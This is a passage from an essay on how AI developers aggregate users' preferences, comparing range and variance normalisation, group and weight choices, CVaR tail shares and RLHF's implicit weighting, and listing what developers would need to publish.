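They interpret the multiplier as the rater's rationality and assume that everyone is judging the same true reward. Someone who consistently prefers the opposite answer therefore gets a negative multiplier, which they describe as "non-expert or even adversarial behavior". That description may be right for factual questions, but for a choice between a secular and a spiritual reply, it would treat a difference in taste as a defect in the rater.

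The unit is less of a problem when the columns are hypotheses about one user, because the same person made all the choices, presumably with about the same care whichever hypothesis is true. Asking people to choose between gambles would help a developer measure the relative sizes of each person's gains, but as Mongin and Pivato explain, the inferred utilities would still have an arbitrary zero and unit.

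### Normalising people's scores

Developers can also put people on a common scale by formula. The best-known method is range normalisation, which scores each person's worst option 0 and best option 1. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer variance normalisation, which rescales scores so that each person's have the same variance across the options. They focus on decisions by someone unsure which moral theory is correct, but think their arguments are also relevant to comparisons between people.

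The two methods can disagree. Suppose a chatbot could give ten answers. Maya likes five of them equally and dislikes the other five equally. Noor loves one, hates one and places the other eight exactly halfway between. The chatbot must choose between the answer Noor loves, which Maya dislikes, and one that Maya likes and Noor finds acceptable.

| | Maya's gain from the answer she likes | Noor's loss from that answer | Higher sum |
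|---|---|---|---|
| Range normalisation | 1 | 0.5 | Maya's answer |
| Variance normalisation | 2 | 2.24 | Noor's answer |

Range normalisation treats everyone's best option as equally good and everyone's worst as equally bad. Variance normalisation treats everyone's preferences as equally strong overall, so Noor's rare strong preference counts for more. MacAskill and colleagues defend it as giving everyone "equal say", because the standard deviation measures how far a person's scores are from complete indifference.

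They also distinguish three purposes for normalising: estimating how strongly people really feel, stopping people with very strong preferences from dominating, and helping people reach an agreement when no true comparison exists. A developer should say which purpose applies, because evidence that Noor really does care more would be a reason to abandon normalisation if the aim were accuracy, but not if the aim were to limit her influence.

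Normalisation can also make a decision depend on options that nobody would choose. When Ann and Ben have only the city and the suburb to consider, range normalisation scores the city 0 for Ann and 1 for Ben, and the suburb 1 and 0, so the totals tie. If a remote farm worth 20 to Ann and 30 to Ben is added, the city scores 0.8 for Ann and 1 for Ben, while the suburb still scores 1 and 0, so the city wins by 1.8 to 1. If the farm is worth 60 to Ann and 0 to Ben instead, the suburb wins by 1.77 to 1.

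MacAskill and colleagues avoid some of this by normalising across every decision a person might face, although they admit that this is much harder in practice. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about related work, notes that no normalisation can respect unanimous preferences, avoid dictatorship and also be immune to lying. Gustafsson finds, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, that over a sequence of choices variance normalisation can recommend a course that is worse than the opposite one according to every moral theory under consideration.

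Variance normalisation doesn't fix levels, which is the bigger difficulty for a tail objective. MacAskill and colleagues want to maximise a sum, so they don't need to adjust anyone's average, but a developer who wants to find the worst-off user does. If she follows the common statistical practice of setting every average to zero, she assumes that all users are equally well off on average.

Range normalisation sets a zero point, but Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) show in *Fair Utilitarianism* that it can make cautious people look better off than they are. Suppose two people each have an income of 25 on a scale from 0 to 100. One is indifferent to risk and has a normalised utility of 0.25. The other is risk-averse, with a square-root utility function, and has a normalised utility of 0.5. Maximin would then help the first person, even though their incomes are equal and risk aversion is, if anything,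 a burden.

Fleurbaey and Zuber propose giving everyone's utility the same level and slope at the poverty line. A chatbot has no poverty line, but a developer could ask all users to rate the same barely adequate answer and use it as the common point. This would still be a value judgement, as Fleurbaey and Zuber acknowledge of their own proposal, but users could see and dispute it.

Equal say makes less sense for reward hypotheses than for people. MacAskill and colleagues mention the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. Suppose a user barely minds which answer she gets under one hypothesis but minds a great deal under another. Giving the two hypotheses the same variance would discard useful information about how much she cares, without making anything fairer.

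### Who belongs to which group

Developers often compare groups instead of individuals, because they have too little data about each person. In the running table, maximin can choose any of the three policies, depending on the groups:

| Groups | Lowest average, A | Lowest average, B | Lowest average, C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten individuals | 0 | 6 | 5 | B |
| People 1 and 2 together, everyone else separate | 5 | 6 | 6.5 | C |
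| All ten together | 9 | 6 | 8.5 | A |

The person in column 1 gets nothing under policy A, however people are grouped. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose minimum welfare floors but let a developer set a floor for a group instead of for each member, which can hide a member who gets nothing.

CVaR gives the developer less freedom than the lowest group average does, because it uses the worst-off group of a given size, whoever belongs to it. If every group contains at least 20% of the population, a policy's lowest group average is never worse than its CVaR at q = 20%, and the developer can make it look better by choosing convenient groups. But speakers of a minority language who want to know how well a chatbot serves them still need an average for their own group.

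### What a weight means

Suppose a policy gives 0 to 5% of a larger population and 10 to everyone else. At q = 20%, the policy's CVaR is (0.05 × 0 + 0.15 × 10)/0.20 = 7.5. If the people who get 0 rarely use the chatbot and write only 1% of the messages, weighting people by how many messages they write raises the CVaR to 9.5, although nobody has received a better answer.

If the columns are reward hypotheses, the same change can reflect a real reduction in risk. Suppose a developer starts with a 5% probability that a policy is worthless, and further evidence reduces that probability to 1%. The CVaR again rises from 7.5 to 9.5, as it should.

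Giving each person the same weight, by contrast, expresses a view about equality, which data about users cannot confirm. Mongin and Pivato point out that in Harsanyi's version of the veil of ignorance, the observer's equal chances of being each person come from a rule for reasoning under ignorance, not from the value of equality. If ignorance were the only justification, another impartial observer could choose unequal probabilities, and the theory would give no reason to prefer one observer's ranking to the other's.

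### Who sets the tail share

The policy that gives 5% of people nothing has a minimum of 0, but its CVaR depends heavily on q:

| Tail share q | 5% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 |

An alternative that gives everyone 8 has a CVaR of 8 at every tail share q. A developer who sets q below 25% will choose it, while one who sets q above 25% will accept that 5% of people get nothing, though both could truthfully say they gave priority to the worst-off.

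Developers may treat this as a matter of tuning. Zou and colleagues call the penalty strength in one version of their method a "knob" and set it using a small held-out sample. Such a sample can show how each setting affects the average and the tail, but not how much of the average to give up for a better tail. Showing people a few policies with different effects, as Kim and colleagues did for the health programme, at least lets them discuss that question directly.

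### Who has a column

Leaving someone out of the table can matter more than any choice of formula. Without the person in column 1, policy A gives 10 to everyone who remains and is best under every rule from the mean to maximin.

A company may have data only from paid annotators, who are different people from its users and from those who gave up on the product. Others never use the product but are affected by it, such as a job applicant whom an employer's chatbot assesses. Blackorby and Bossert say explicitly that their chapter considers only human beings. They acknowledge that animals' interests could also count in social evaluation and tell readers where to read about that alternative.

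The table can also contain the wrong people. Wojtowicz and colleagues test their methods partly on survey choices about kidney allocation. They calculate welfare for the survey respondents, measuring how closely the system's decisions match each respondent's preferences. Raising the lowest welfare in that table would protect the most dissatisfied respondent, who may be healthy, rather than the patient in the greatest danger.

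Their results also show why a developer might be tempted to leave people out. Using chatbot preferences from 2,387 annotators, they required that no one's welfare fall below a floor. This lowered average welfare because a small number of annotators had floors that were hard to meet, and including them left everyone else worse off. Dropping those annotators would raise the reported average and remove the conflict from the table.

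### Averages hide the same choices

Most of these complaints also apply to averaging, which requires columns, weights and a common unit. Ordinary RLHF sets all three implicitly.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of RLHF. They assume that people's utilities are linear in a known set of features, that the questions in training resemble those in use, and that the model chooses between answers with the probabilities it learned from the pooled labels. Such a model has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery that picks a random labeller for each question and gives the answer that labeller would choose. A group's weight is then its share of the labels. If 70% of a company's labels come from one country, people there have 70% of the influence, even if they are only 20% of users.

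Pooling can also discard the strength of people's preferences. Suppose 90 people would each gain 1 from answer X and 10 would each gain 20 from answer Y. If the labellers always choose the answer they prefer, the lottery gives X 90% of the time. A utilitarian would always give Y, because its total gain is 200, compared with 90 for X. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case such a lottery can lose almost all achievable welfare, although the loss was limited in the four datasets they studied.

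In the data on chatbot preferences, both ordinary RLHF and the utilitarian rule left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. Setting a floor has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Wojtowicz and colleagues admit that weights and floors concentrate power in whoever sets them, but reply that RLHF already distributes influence and harm, and that their method makes the consequences "explicit and contestable".

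*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines another choice that ordinary aggregation can hide, which is whether to keep only the most popular answer. The study asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot answers to questions about local life. Three people saw each prompt with three answers and could accept as many as they liked. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two answers, so keeping only the most popular one would have discarded another that most people also accepted. One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

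The 79% is weaker evidence of cultural disagreement than it may seem. Participants accepted 65% of answers overall, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, and Chua and colleagues report that some discarded answers reflected coherent local or cultural points of view.

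Their results also suggest that an unnoticed detail, such as how ties are broken, can matter a lot. The answers in position A won on 57 prompts and those in position B on 36, although participants accepted the B answers more often overall (220 times against 212). Ties are common with three raters, so a rule that broke them in favour of A could explain the difference. A tail objective wouldn't necessarily help, because it also discards acceptable alternatives if it selects a single answer.

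The reply answers only part of the objection. Computing the sum doesn't require knowing who is worst off, but computing CVaR does, so a developer who switches to CVaR has to make a further judgement about levels, which comparisons between answers cannot support. She also has to choose q, although averaging is itself a choice of q = 100%, which developers rarely present as a decision. Once a company states that it uses q = 20%, anyone can work out that a group making up 5% of users could get nothing while the score stayed at 7.5, and ask whether that is acceptable.

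### What a developer would have to publish

For outsiders to check these choices, a developer would have to publish at least the following:

- whose judgements supplied the columns, how she recruited those people, and which affected people have no column
- what a score measures, how she made scores comparable between people, and what a score of zero means
- how she formed any groups, and how much outcomes vary within each one
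- what each weight represents, such as a person, a message, a label or the probability of a hypothesis, and the evidence for any probabilities
- the rule and its settings, with the trade-off they imply between someone in the tail and someone outside it
- which policies would have won under other reasonable scales, groups, weights and tail shares
- who made each of these decisions, and how the people affected can challenge them

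Some of this would have to be summarized, since detailed scores could identify individuals. Wojtowicz and colleagues regard who should make the decisions as a question of governance and leave it open.

The statement for the running table could be short. The developer gave ten users one column each, with equal weights and no groups. The users rated the answers themselves, from 0 for useless to 10 for excellent, and she assumed that they used the scale in the same way. She set the tail share q at 20%, so the two worst-served users determined the score, and she chose policy C. She would have chosen B with a tail share below 15% and A with one above 50%. The user in column 1 could then argue for a smaller tail share, and the other nine, who would all do better under A, could argue for a larger one.
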